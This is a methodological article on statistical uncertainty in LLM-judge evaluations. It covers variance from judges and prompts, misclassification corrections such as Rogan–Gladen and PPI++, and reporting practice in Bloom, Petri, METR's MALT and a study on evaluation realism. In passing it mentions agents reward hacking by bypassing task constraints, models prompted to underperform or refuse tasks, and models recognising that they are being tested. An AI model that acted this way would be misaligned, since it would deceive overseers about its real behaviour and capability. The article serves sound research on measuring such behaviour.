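Random variation in runs and judge calls needs no separate term because it already adds to the spread of the labels. The spread does not reflect the effect of the choice of judge and prompt, because both are the same for every transcript. If the evaluator uses a calibration set to correct the rate for the judge's errors, the interval should also cover the uncertainty in the estimates of sensitivity and specificity.

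*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) estimates how much uncertainty ordinary standard errors miss. Three judges scored four models' responses to 36 prompts from the safety benchmark AILuminate, with five wordings of the judging prompt and eight repetitions. Differences in how high the judges scored overall accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score. Judges' disagreements about particular responses added 16.7%, and their different reactions to the prompt wording added 12.4%. Repetition contributed less than 0.5%. In this study and another on political texts, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than ones that included such sources of variation.

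The reason is that averaging reduces each source only by the number of times the evaluator sampled it. Leaving out combinations of sources, the variance of a rate is roughly

scenario variance / number of scenarios + judge variance / number of judges + prompt variance / number of prompts + remaining variance / number of labels

With one judge, adding scenarios does not shrink the second term. Suppose equally defensible judges would give rates with a standard deviation of 3 points. For 100 scenarios with 10 runs each, adding this to the scenario error widens the interval from ±3.9 to ±7.0 points. Using ten times as many scenarios would only reduce it to ±6.0, while averaging the rates from three judges on the original scenarios would reduce it to about ±5.2.

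This also explains why an interval can get worse as the sample grows. Messing simulated samples from 4,676 comparisons of chatbot answers. The interval from one judge and one prompt had reasonable coverage with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 it contained the target value only 78% of the time. The target was the average verdict of three judges with five prompts, not that of human voters, so the simulation shows how poorly one judge represents a panel but not whether the panel is right.

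Other studies appear to disagree about which source is largest, mostly because they measure different things:

| Study | Finding | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| *CyclicJudge* (2026) | Differences in judges' overall levels made up over 94% of the variance | A benchmark average |
| *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) | Differences between texts made up only 34.4% of the variance across seven models | A single score |
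| *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) | Noise between repeated calls made up 44.7% of the variance | A single score |
| *MÖVE* (2026) | Scores varied two to four times as much between judges as between 10 runs of one judge | A single score |
| *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) | New responses from the tested model added 1.6 to 3.1 times as much variance as rerunning the judges | A benchmark average |

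Noise of 44.7% in a single score is serious for anyone acting on one transcript, but it largely averages out over 1,000, whereas a judge's overall leniency does not. In *CyclicJudge*, scenarios were the largest source of variance in single scores on the MT-Bench question set, but judges were the largest source in the average, because averaging over many scenarios had reduced only the scenarios' share. The *Office Comprehension Benchmark* doesn't contradict this, because it kept the same three judges throughout and so measured only how much they varied when rerun. Its result is a good reason to collect more responses once the judges are fixed, but provides little evidence of what a different panel would have found.

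Whether the interval should include uncertainty from the choice of judge depends on the claim. If the claim is "this judge, with this prompt, flags 12% of such conversations", the judge is part of the definition and adds no uncertainty. But the judge is only a means of measurement if the claim is "this model deceives users in 12% of conversations", so an interval that ignores the choice of judge overstates the precision. Messing notes that his intervals are too wide when the target is a fixed panel.

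For the broader claim, folding the judges into one wide interval also only partly solves the problem, because three judges give a very rough estimate of how much judges vary, and an average of three lenient judges is still lenient. Recording each judge's rate separately, next to an interval for the scenarios, is more informative. If the rates are 9%, 12% and 17%, readers can see that the judges differ, and reference labels can then help show which judge is closest.

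### What the method field must say

Three evaluators each report "12% ± 2". Assume again that runs of the same scenario have a correlation of 0.3.

| | Many scenarios | Fixed scenarios | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Data** | 1,000 scenarios, one run each | 100 scenarios, seven runs each | 100 scenarios, ten runs each |
| **Level** | 95% | 95% | One standard error, about 68% |
| **Formula** | Normal approximation | Normal approximation | Normal approximation, clustered |
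| **Resampling unit** | Scenario | Run within a scenario | Scenario |
| **Sources covered** | Scenarios, runs, judge calls | Runs, judge calls | Scenarios, runs, judge calls |
| **95% interval for new scenarios** | 10.0% to 14.0% | 8.0% to 16.0% | 8.1% to 15.9% |

The printed results are identical, but only the first evaluator has shown that the rate on new scenarios is likely to be within 2 points of 12%, and only if the judge and prompt stay the same.

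Published benchmarks use a mix of these practices. According to Messing, the agent benchmarks MLE-bench and PaperBench report the standard error between reruns of the same tasks, while OpenAI resamples attempts at each problem for its system cards and warns that the resulting intervals can be too narrow. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents that work in a command line, also treats its 89 tasks as fixed. Its published intervals do not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard. When Messing allowed for variation between tasks and between harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

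One of the four entries the method field needs is the level, which should record whether the figure is a 95% interval, another interval or a standard error, and whether it applies to each result separately. If an evaluator reports 20 behaviours with separate 95% intervals, on average about one of the 20 will miss the value it is meant to cover. To have about a 95% chance that all 20 cover their values, the intervals have to be roughly one and a half times as wide.

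The formula entry should name the method, such as Wilson or the normal approximation, and any adjustment for clustering or pairing. The resampling unit is whatever the evaluator treats as an independent draw, such as a scenario, a run or a family of related scenarios, and its entry should include the number of units. The list of sources of uncertainty should include those held fixed as well as those the interval covers, because readers tend to assume that the interval covers any source not mentioned.

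For the running example with unrelated transcripts, the whole field fits in a few lines: "95%, two-sided, single result; Wilson; unit: scenario (1,000, one run each); covers scenarios, runs and judge calls; judge, rubric and prompt fixed; naive rate, no correction for judge error."

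## How can the judge's errors be carried into the aggregate?

Solving the misclassification identity for the true rate gives a correction:

corrected rate = (naive rate + specificity − 1) / J

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this estimator in 1978 for working out how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The numerator subtracts the share of transcripts the judge would flag even if the behaviour never occurred. On average, this leaves J times the true rate, so the estimator divides by J. If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 120 of 1,000 transcripts, the corrected rate is (0.12 − 0.05) / 0.75, or 9.3%.

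The corrected rate is only as accurate as the error rates used to calculate it. Suppose the specificity of 0.95 came from 100 harmless transcripts, of which the judge left 95 unflagged. The 95% interval for the specificity then runs from about 0.89 to 0.98, and across that range the corrected rate goes from roughly 1% to 13%.

The estimator can also return impossible values. With 40 flags in 1,000 transcripts, the corrected rate for the same judge is −1.3%, because it flagged fewer transcripts than its false-positive rate alone would produce. Evaluators usually report this as zero. They should store the negative value too, because replacing negative estimates with zero makes an average over several models too high.

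### An interval from two samples

Lee and colleagues build a confidence interval that covers both the transcripts the judge read and the calibration set. The variance of the corrected rate θ is approximately

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁ ] / J²

Here p is the naive rate among n transcripts, and the calibration set contains m₀ harmless and m₁ deceptive transcripts. To make the interval more reliable in small samples, Lee and colleagues add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts behind sensitivity and specificity, and about two of each to the count behind the naive rate. They also shift the centre slightly and cut off the interval at 0% and 100%.

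With 100 harmless and 100 deceptive calibration transcripts, the interval around 9.3% runs from 1.9% to 14.6%. The 100 harmless transcripts account for about three quarters of the variance, and the 1,000 judged transcripts for about a fifth. Having the judge read 100,000 transcripts would therefore narrow the interval only slightly, to between 2.3% and 13.8%.

A better division of the human labels helps more. Lee and colleagues recommend starting with a pilot of, for example, ten transcripts of each kind, then choosing

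m₀ / m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity)]

In the example, this ratio is about 3.7, so 200 labels should cover 157 harmless and 43 deceptive transcripts. The interval would narrow from 12.8 to 10.9 points if the error rates stayed the same. The 43 deceptive transcripts would be hard to find, because at a rate of 9.3% annotators would have to read about 460 transcripts chosen at random.

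Lee and colleagues' interval contained the true rate in about 95% of runs at each of the 21 true rates in the simulation with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. The naive interval almost always missed in that simulation. They also tested their interval on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two chatbot answers, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and 10% of the votes as the calibration set. Over 100 random splits, the intervals for six chatbots' win rates covered the true value 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

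Correcting the rates did not always improve the ranking of those six chatbots:

| Judge | Naive rates give the exact human ranking | Corrected rates give it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0% of splits | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1, calibration set of 40% | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1's naive rates already ranked the chatbots well, so a correction based on few human labels mostly added noise, though it helped when there were more labels. Fiedler cites a similar warning from epidemiology, where Matthias Greiner showed in 2003 that a corrected rate can have a larger average squared error than the naive one.

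The correction extends to labels with more than two categories, such as scores. Lee and colleagues replace sensitivity and specificity with a table of how often the judge gives each score to items with each true score, and invert that table. In a simulation with six categories, 1,000 items and 200 calibration items, the correction moved four of the category counts closer to the truth. The other two ended up about as far off as before, in the opposite direction. A ten-point scale would need a table with 100 entries, too many to estimate reliably from 200 labels.

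Many evaluators want to know only whether a rate is below a safety limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Rodrigues, 2026) uses the judge's estimated error rates to set a stricter cut-off for the naive rate, so that the chance of wrongly passing an unsafe model stays below a chosen level. Suppose the limit is a 5% deception rate. At that rate, the example judge would flag 8.75% of transcripts on average. By the normal approximation, the naive rate from 1,000 transcripts would have to fall below about 7.3% to pass if the error rates were known exactly, and below about 5.0% if they were estimated from 100 transcripts of each kind. With the 5.0% cut-off, a model that never deceives would fail about half the time because of the judge's false flags.

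### Prediction-powered inference

Evaluators can also correct the rate without estimating sensitivity or specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a method that makes no assumptions about the model producing the labels. Suppose again that annotators find 20 deceptive transcripts in a further random 200 from the same source. This time, the judge flags 16 of those 20, and 9 of the other 180. The calculation has three steps:

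1. Find the naive rate on the 1,000 transcripts without human labels, which is 12%.
2. On the 200 transcripts with human labels, subtract the human rate from the judge's rate. This gives 12.5% − 10% = 2.5 points, the judge's average error.
3. Subtract this error from the naive rate, which gives 9.5%.

The uncertainty comes from the naive rate and from the estimate of the average error. If the judge is poor, the second part can be so noisy that the interval is wider than one from the human labels alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this with a weight, λ:

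estimate = human rate + λ × (naive rate − judge's rate on the human-labelled set)

The human rate of 10% is the starting point. The judge flagged 12.5% of the 200 transcripts but only 12% of the 1,000, so the 200 probably contained slightly more deception than usual, and the human rate should come down a little. How far depends on how closely the judge's labels follow the human ones. With λ at zero the judge has no influence, and with λ at one the result is ordinary prediction-powered inference. For yes-or-no labels, the best value is

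λ = n / (n + m) × covariance of human and judge labels / variance of judge labels

where m is the number of transcripts with human labels. In the example λ is 0.51, and the estimate is 9.7%.

The same 200 human labels can therefore support four estimates:

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval (normal approximation) |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 10.0% | ± 4.2 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 9.3% | ± 5.2 points |
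| Prediction-powered inference | 9.5% | ± 4.1 points |
| PPI++ | 9.7% | ± 3.3 points |

PPI++ does as well as about 325 human labels alone. Rogan–Gladen does worse than using the human labels without the judge. Lee and colleagues work out when their correction beats human labels alone, assuming the judge can read unlimited transcripts. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85%, and the true rate must not be too close to 0% or 100%. None of the seven judges they assessed on Chatbot Arena met these conditions, but GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval, another set of chatbot comparisons.

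*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that the ordering in the table holds generally for yes-or-no labels in large samples. PPI++ has the smallest variance any such method can achieve without further assumptions, followed by ordinary prediction-powered inference and then Rogan–Gladen, unless the judge is perfect. In simulations with 2,000 items and 20 to 200 human labels, PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than ordinary prediction-powered intervals. For a judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.6, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals. The simulated judges were all fairly weak, with a sensitivity and specificity of at most 0.8, and the gap is smaller for better judges.

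The paper also tested the methods on human votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide for PPI++, 35 to 44 for ordinary prediction-powered inference and 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen. Each calibration set had only 41 to 49 votes, but those votes alone would give an interval at most 26 points wide by the normal approximation. The judges' J was between 0.14 and 0.46, so their labels seem to have added almost nothing to the human votes.

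When human labels are this scarce, outside knowledge about the judge can help. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) estimates the true rate and the judge's error rates together, while restricting the error rates to a plausible range. This reduced the variance most when labels were scarce, but added a small bias. Evaluators who use such restrictions have to record them, because they partly determine the estimate.

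### What each method needs from the calibration set

The Rogan–Gladen estimator gives imprecise estimates, but its main advantage is that the calibration set can have a different deception rate from the transcripts under test, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on both. Prediction-powered inference and PPI++ need human-labelled transcripts drawn from the same source as the rest.

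The estimates diverge when half the calibration set is deceptive. The judge flags 80 of 100 deceptive calibration transcripts and 5 of 100 harmless ones. It flags 120 of the 1,000 transcripts under test. Rogan–Gladen still gives 9.3%. Prediction-powered inference gives 19.5%, because the judge's average error on the calibration set is now −7.5 points. PPI++ gives 30.5%, because it starts from the 50% rate in the human labels. Lee and colleagues compared five estimators in simulations where the true rate was 50% in the test data and between 25% and 75% in the calibration data, and found that only Rogan–Gladen remained unbiased.

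This suggests a way to save money. An evaluator comparing ten models with PPI++ needs reference labels on each model's own transcripts, or 2,000 labels at 200 per model. With Rogan–Gladen, the evaluator could label 200 transcripts from one model and apply the resulting error rates to all ten. (Changing the judge is cheaper under either method, since the new judge can label the same human-labelled transcripts.)

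Sharing a calibration set across models assumes that the judge makes the same errors on every model. If two models share one, the corrected difference between them is the naive difference divided by J, so the correction cannot reverse a wrong ranking. It enlarges the whole naive difference, including any part that came from the judge making different errors on the two models.

### Fiedler's test with two models and two judges

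In simulations with a true difference of 5 points between two models, Fiedler found that shared calibration became more biased as the gap between the judge's J on the two models widened. When J was 0.3 on one model and 0.6 on the other, shared calibration produced more bias and worse coverage than the naive difference. PPI++ with separate labels for each model remained comparatively stable.

Fiedler's real data came from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions. Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B judged whether the written reasoning led to the correct answer, without seeing the final choice. The answer key supplied the reference labels, and a random third of the questions formed the calibration set. The shared correction used only the labels for Qwen's answers, as if Qwen were an established model and Gemma 3 a new one with no labelling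 budget.

In biology, Gemma 3 was the better model by 4.8 percentage points. These are the estimates of Gemma 3's lead, with 95% intervals:

| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibration | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |
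| PPI++, half the calibration questions | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | 13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |
| PPI++, all the calibration questions | 14.2 (9.0 to 19.5) | 13.3 (8.2 to 18.5) |

The naive estimates have the wrong sign because the judges accepted Qwen's correct answers far more often than Gemma 3's. Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers and 75% of Gemma 3's, along with more than 60% of each model's wrong answers. Its J was 0.38 on Qwen and only 0.09 on Gemma 3. Shared calibration divided the naive difference of −12.7 points by 0.38, which made it almost three times as large but left the sign wrong, and the interval still excluded zero. Separate calibration removed the false certainty, but the interval was too wide to be useful.

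PPI++ estimated the direction of the difference correctly but overestimated its size, and three of its four intervals missed the true value. Fiedler links this to the judges' poor quality. Low J doesn't fully explain it, because PPI++ gives a poor judge little weight and relies mostly on the reference labels. Both judges used the same split of the questions and produced almost the same errors, so the calibration third may have favoured Gemma 3 by chance. The split would have to be unusual, since the true difference is more than three standard errors from the estimates that used all the calibration questions.

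The other subjects show that a reassuring check on J is not enough. In mathematics, the models were almost tied, with Gemma 3 ahead by 0.3 points. The interval for the difference in Mistral Large's J included zero, which gave no clear sign that sharing was unsafe. Yet shared calibration put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points, with an interval from −15.6 to −3.0. Fiedler gives a formula for the bias in the rate of a model A that borrows model B's calibration:

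bias = [θ_A × (J_A − J_B) − (specificity_A − specificity_B)] / J_B

For Gemma 3 in mathematics, this comes to −5.4 points, most of the actual error of −7.3. PPI++ estimated the difference between the models at −0.9 points or closer to zero, and all of its intervals contained the true value.

In engineering, the interval for the difference in Mistral Large's J also included zero, but its specificity clearly differed between Gemma 3 (0.64) and Qwen (0.80). Shared calibration put Gemma 3 ahead by 20.8 points when its true lead was 1.2 points.

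In law, Mistral Large's naive rates put Gemma 3's accuracy at 72% and Qwen's at 70%, when the true figures were 33% and 31%. The estimated difference between them was 2.5 points, close to the true 2.6, but only because the two errors happened to be almost equal. Readers shown only that difference could not have known how badly the judge had performed.

Fiedler's study covers two models and one test, so it shows that these failures happen but not how often. Its reporting checklist has seven points:

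1. State what the figure estimates, whether it is naive or corrected, and by which method.
2. Treat the estimate of one model's rate and the comparison of two models as separate tasks.
3. Give the size of the calibration set and say whether models shared it. Sharing needs a justification.
4. Report confidence intervals and the sources of variation they cover, and keep paired items together when resampling.
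5. Report sensitivity, specificity and J, with intervals.
6. For a comparison, report the difference in J between the models, with an interval.
7. If J is low or differs between models, weaken the claim. Do not pick the method with the most favourable result.

These checks reduce the savings from sharing, because the evaluator needs some reference labels from every model to find out whether sharing is safe.

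### When nobody recorded the judge's errors

If a record shows only that a judge flagged 120 of 1,000 transcripts, the true deception rate could be 12% with a perfect judge, 0% with a judge that wrongly flags 12% of honest transcripts, or 100% with a judge that catches only 12% of lies. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) proves that, without outside information about the errors, labels from repeated prompts or several models leave every rate from 0% to 100% possible, even if deceptive transcripts receive more flags on average than harmless ones.

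Assumptions about the judge narrow the range. If its sensitivity is 0.80, the corrected rate depends on specificity like this:

| Assumed specificity | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected rate | 15% | 9.3% | 2.9% | 0% |

If J is above zero, a specificity below 0.88 would make the corrected rate negative, so the naive rate rules out a value that low, apart from sampling error.

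*Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) assumed ranges for the error rates of COVID-19 tests, because nobody knew exactly how accurate the tests were early in the pandemic, and reported every infection rate consistent with those ranges. If an evaluator assumes that the judge's sensitivity is between 0.60 and 0.90 and its specificity is between 0.90 and 0.99, the deception rate is between 2.5% and 18.6%. Using both ends of the Wilson interval for the naive rate widens this to between 0.2% and 22%. The record should include the assumed ranges so that readers who find them too optimistic can substitute their own.

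Bounds are more useful when the naive rate is low. If a judge flags 5 of 1,000 transcripts and catches at least half of all deception, the deception rate is at most 1%, or about 2.3% after allowing for sampling error. This bound needs no assumption about specificity, because any false flags would mean that the true rate is even lower. To show that a model does deceive, however, the evaluator has to know something about false flags.

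### Labelling a fresh random sample

The better remedy is to collect the missing reference labels. If the 1,000 transcripts still exist, the evaluator can draw 200 at random and have annotators label them without seeing the judge's flags. This works even if the provider has withdrawn the judge, because the judge doesn't have to run again. PPI++ can then combine the 200 human labels with the judge's labels on the other 800 transcripts, which gives an interval of about 3.3 points on either side of the estimate.

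A hand-picked sample can't replace a random one, because the reasons for choosing a transcript are often related to whether the judge labels it correctly. Textbook examples of deception and honesty are easier to label than ordinary transcripts. If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.99 on them, the corrected rate will be 11.7% instead of the 9.3% that its real error rates would give. A sample of difficult cases would exaggerate the judge's errors.

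Another common shortcut is to read only the flagged transcripts. If annotators confirm 75 of the 120 flags, at least 7.5% of the transcripts are deceptive. But they can't tell from this review how many deceptive transcripts the judge missed, and any sensitivity they calculated from it would be 100%.

Random sampling can still favour the flagged transcripts, as long as the evaluator records each transcript's chance of selection. Suppose annotators read 100 of the 120 flagged transcripts and find 62 deceptive, then read 100 of the 880 unflagged ones and find 2. Weighting each group by its share of the whole gives

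0.12 × 62% + 0.88 × 2% = 9.2%

Without the weights, the estimate would be 64 out of 200, or 32%. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the unflagged group, where the rate of 2 in 100 has a Wilson interval of 0.6% to 7.0%.

Even with a well-chosen sample, the corrected rate only estimates the rate the annotators would report. Suppose the true deception rate is 10%, and annotators catch 90% of deceptive transcripts and wrongly flag 2% of harmless ones. If their mistakes are unrelated to the judge's, a judge with a true sensitivity of 80% will appear to have one of 67.5%, and the corrected rate will settle at 10.8%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to remove this error when the annotators' own error rates are known. The method assumes that, among transcripts with the same true label, the judge is no more likely to err where a human has erred. That assumption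 fails if a skilful lie leads both to the same mistake.

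## What do published behavioural evaluations record?

Evaluators usually publish detailed descriptions of their prompts and models, but say much less about the people who checked the judge. Five recent publications show where the gaps tend to be.

Two of them introduced tools. Gupta and colleagues released Bloom in December 2025, with rates of four behaviours for 16 models. Anthropic announced Petri with average scores for deception, sycophancy and other behaviours. The third is MALT, a data set of 10,919 labelled runs by AI agents on software and research tasks. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, published it in October 2025.

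The other two build on these tools. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried to make Petri's simulated conversations harder to recognise as tests. They needed a judge for evaluation awareness, which here means that a model says it thinks it is being tested. The *Alignment Leaderboard* from Prolific, a company that recruits people for research studies, ranks models on 37 behaviours using scenarios made with Bloom.

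### How many people labelled how many transcripts?

Gupta and colleagues checked Bloom's judge against 40 transcripts that they had labelled by hand. They say they labelled them "independently", but don't report how many people took part or how many read each transcript. "Independently" could mean that several people worked separately, or only that they labelled without using the judge's scores. The number of candidate judges is also unclear, since the main text gives 11 and the appendix gives 12. The 40 transcripts cover 12 behaviours, an average of just over three each, which is too few to tell whether the judge recognises sycophancy better than sabotage.

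For MALT, contractors and METR staff reviewed 2,690 runs. METR does not state how many people read each run or how often they agreed. The agreement rate would be useful because METR labels what an agent attempted, whether or not it succeeded, and acknowledges that attempts can be ambiguous.

MALT also shows why a count of labels can differ from a count of transcripts. METR lists 103 examples of reward hacking that it had not prompted. This is the total for two labels, one for bypassing a task's constraints and one for ignoring its instructions. According to METR's breakdown by model, five runs have both labels, so the 103 examples come from 98 runs.

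Ahlqvist and colleagues give the clearest count, stating that one of them rated 65 transcripts. With only one annotator, they could not measure agreement. The *Alignment Leaderboard* gives a pool size of 50 people, but not how many responses they rated or how many people rated each response.

### Which transcripts did people read?

The 40 transcripts for Bloom came from across the whole range of scores. This is a sensible way to test a judge on mild and severe cases, but it also raises the correlation. For example, if a judge's score equals the human score plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, the correlation is 0.86 when the human scores have a standard deviation of 3. If most transcripts are harmless and the human scores have a standard deviation of only 1, the same judge has a correlation of 0.49. So a correlation from a deliberately varied set doesn't show how well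 the judge will do on a model that rarely misbehaves.

Ahlqvist and colleagues started with 352 transcripts and kept the 72 that at least one judge had flagged for evaluation awareness. The annotator skipped seven because of their language. Nobody read the 280 unflagged transcripts, so the ratings measure how well judges score flagged transcripts but not how many cases of evaluation awareness all the judges missed.

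This gap affects one of their results, a comparison of ordinary Petri conversations with more realistic ones. They used the human ratings and counted every unflagged transcript as unaware. On a scale from 0 to 1, evaluation awareness was 0.33 lower in the realistic conversations, with a 95% interval from 0.21 to 0.44. They disclose the assumption about unflagged transcripts, which would overturn the finding only if the judges had missed many aware transcripts, mostly among the realistic conversations.

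METR found its examples of reward hacking by looking for anomalous scores, searching for words such as "cheating" and "exploit", and using models to classify runs. People then reviewed each example. METR created another 1,505 examples by instructing Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform, refuse tasks or otherwise misbehave. In total, 1,676 of the 10,919 runs have a label for some behaviour.

Dividing one number by the other gives 15%, but this figure depends on which runs METR included, so it isn't the rate at which agents misbehave. It would have been higher if METR had written more prompts asking for misbehaviour, and lower if it had added more ordinary runs. Leaving out the prompted runs doesn't remove the bias, because METR searched hardest where it expected to find misbehaviour. METR therefore warns that the frequency of labels in MALT is not a meaningful estimate of how common the behaviours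 are. Researchers can still use MALT's examples to test a judge, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity on them carry over to ordinary runs.

### The 8,229 runs that nobody reviewed

Most of MALT consists of runs that METR presumes to be benign because it neither prompted nor detected any misbehaviour. Based on the runs that people reviewed, METR expects 6% of these labels to be wrong. If that estimate is right, about 494 of these runs contain some kind of misbehaviour, nearly three times the 171 unprompted runs in which people confirmed it.

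An evaluator who used all 8,229 runs as harmless transcripts would underestimate a good judge's specificity. A perfect judge would flag the 494 mislabelled runs, which would count as false flags and give it an apparent specificity of 94%. Using that figure to correct a naive rate of 10% would lower it to about 4.3%, even though the 10% was right.

METR gives no interval for the 6%, and the reviewed runs come from different models than the unreviewed ones:

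| Model | Reviewed benign runs | Unreviewed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 988 | 4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 2,467 |
| o1-preview | 1 | 1,947 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 | 1,801 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0 | 1,537 |
| All others | 25 | 473 |
| **Total** | **1,014** | **8,229** |

The estimate therefore seems to depend on the error rate for two models also applying to a largely different group of models. If 3% of the 8,229 unreviewed runs were mislabelled, that would be about 250 runs, and 12% would be nearly 1,000. An interval that covered only sampling error would not include this uncertainty. Reviewing a few hundred of these runs at random would give a direct estimate of their error rate.

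Each run in METR's MALT dataset has a field that records whether a person reviewed it. METR tests its own judges only on reviewed runs, and anyone else using the dataset can do the same.

### How closely did the judges match people?

Claude Opus 4.1 matched the human scores best of the judges that Gupta and colleagues tried for Bloom, with a Spearman correlation (which compares the order of scores, not their values) of 0.86. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was second with 0.75. Neither figure has a published interval, but a standard approximation for 40 transcripts gives about 0.74 to 0.93 for Opus 4.1 and 0.57 to 0.86 for Sonnet 4.5. Because the judges scored the same transcripts, a paired comparison might separate them more clearly than these overlapping intervals suggest.

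A high correlation doesn't guarantee an accurate rate, so Gupta and colleagues also grouped the scores into low (1 to 3), medium (4 to 6) and high (7 to 10). Opus 4.1 and the human labels agreed most consistently in the low and high groups. In the few cases where one was low and the other high, the transcripts were technical or the behaviour was borderline, and Gupta and colleagues found no systematic error. This is reassuring about extreme cases, but Bloom counts a behaviour as present at a score of 7 or above, so its rates also depend on agreement about whether a transcript deserves a 6 or a 7. Gupta and colleagues do not report sensitivity and specificity at that threshold, which would be the most useful figures.

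Bloom also reports another check, which needs no human labels. It used system prompts to give models ten unusual habits, such as flattery or defending inanimate objects, and compared each prompted model with the same model without the prompt. It measured a clearly higher rate in the prompted model for nine of the ten habits. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often. If the judge makes the same errors on both versions, a clear gap means the judge's J is above zero. The size of J is unknown because nobody knows the true rates.

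Ahlqvist and colleagues compared seven ways of judging evaluation awareness with their annotator's ratings. Petri's default judge scores about forty behaviours in a single call. They also tried a judge that scores one behaviour per call with the same rubric text. The errors below are in points on the 1-to-10 scale:

| Judge | Behaviours per call | Spearman correlation | Average size of error | Average judge score minus human rating |
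|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | One | 0.80 | 1.45 | −0.44 |
| Opus 5 | One | 0.82 | 1.60 | −0.15 |
| Opus 5 | All | 0.76 | 1.97 | −1.02 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | One | 0.70 | 1.52 | −0.72 |
| GPT-5.5 | All | 0.49 | 2.71 | −2.46 |
| GPT-5.4 | One | 0.25 | 2.80 | −1.94 |
| GPT-5.4 | All | 0.16 | 3.08 | −2.80 |

With Opus 5, asking about everything at once lowered the average score by almost a full point, even though the model and the definition stayed the same. A record that named only the judge model and the rubric version would not show this change. The differences between models are even larger, and Ahlqvist and colleagues consider the two older models unusable for this measure.

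The annotator saw all the judges' scores and justifications while rating each transcript. Ahlqvist and colleagues hid the judges' names and shuffled their order so that the annotator could not favour a particular judge. For all but eight transcripts, they also hid the model and condition. Seeing several scores at once could still have drawn the annotator's ratings towards the middle of those scores, which would particularly raise agreement with the average of two judges. The measured agreement is therefore probably somewhat overstated.

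These ratings cover only evaluation awareness. Ahlqvist and colleagues also used judges to score how concerning a model's behaviour was and how closely a conversation followed its assigned scenario, but they state that they have not validated those scores against human labels.

The *Alignment Leaderboard* reports a correlation of 0.84 between human scores and those of its judge, Claude Opus 4.5, and a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.73. It calls alpha a measure of "inter-rater agreement" but lists it as evidence that the judge matches people, so readers can't tell whether the 0.73 measures agreement among people or between people and the judge.

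Two less prominent figures on the site are more worrying. The average score was 3.67 out of 5 from people and 4.06 from the judge. If both averages come from similar responses, the judge is more lenient by about 0.4 points, which would raise the pass rate, since a pass requires a score of 4 or 5. The judge also agreed poorly with people about specific failures. Its F1 was 0.33 for the criteria that mark a response as a failure, compared with 0.66 for those that mark a pass. F1 combines the share of the judge's flags that people confirm with the share of people's flags that the judge finds, so at 0.33, at least one of those shares is no higher than a third. The site's explanation for the low figure is that failures are rare. Rarity reduces F1 even if a judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but finding those rare failures is a main purpose of a safety evaluation.

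### Choosing the best judge on the same transcripts

Bloom's judge, Opus 4.1, had the highest correlation among at least 11 judges on those 40 transcripts. Its interval of 0.74 to 0.93 would be appropriate if Gupta and colleagues had chosen Opus 4.1 in advance. A judge can rank first because it is good, because these transcripts happened to suit it, or both, so the top judge's correlation tends to overstate how well it will do on new transcripts.

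If 11 equally good judges each had a true correlation of 0.80 with human scores, their measured correlations on a sample of 40 transcripts would still vary. If their sampling errors were independent, the highest of the 11 correlations would average about 0.88. Real judges score the same transcripts against the same human labels, so their sampling errors are partly shared. Even if half of the variance were shared, the highest correlation would still average about 0.86, which is the figure for Opus 4.1.

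Opus 4.1's published correlation of 0.86 is probably a little too high, by an amount that the usual interval doesn't cover, but this doesn't show that its true correlation is 0.80. The judges were clearly not equally good, since Gupta and colleagues describe two of them as less suitable, and selecting the best judge inflates its correlation less when few others come close. The gap between first and second place also suggests that Opus 4.1 has a real advantage.

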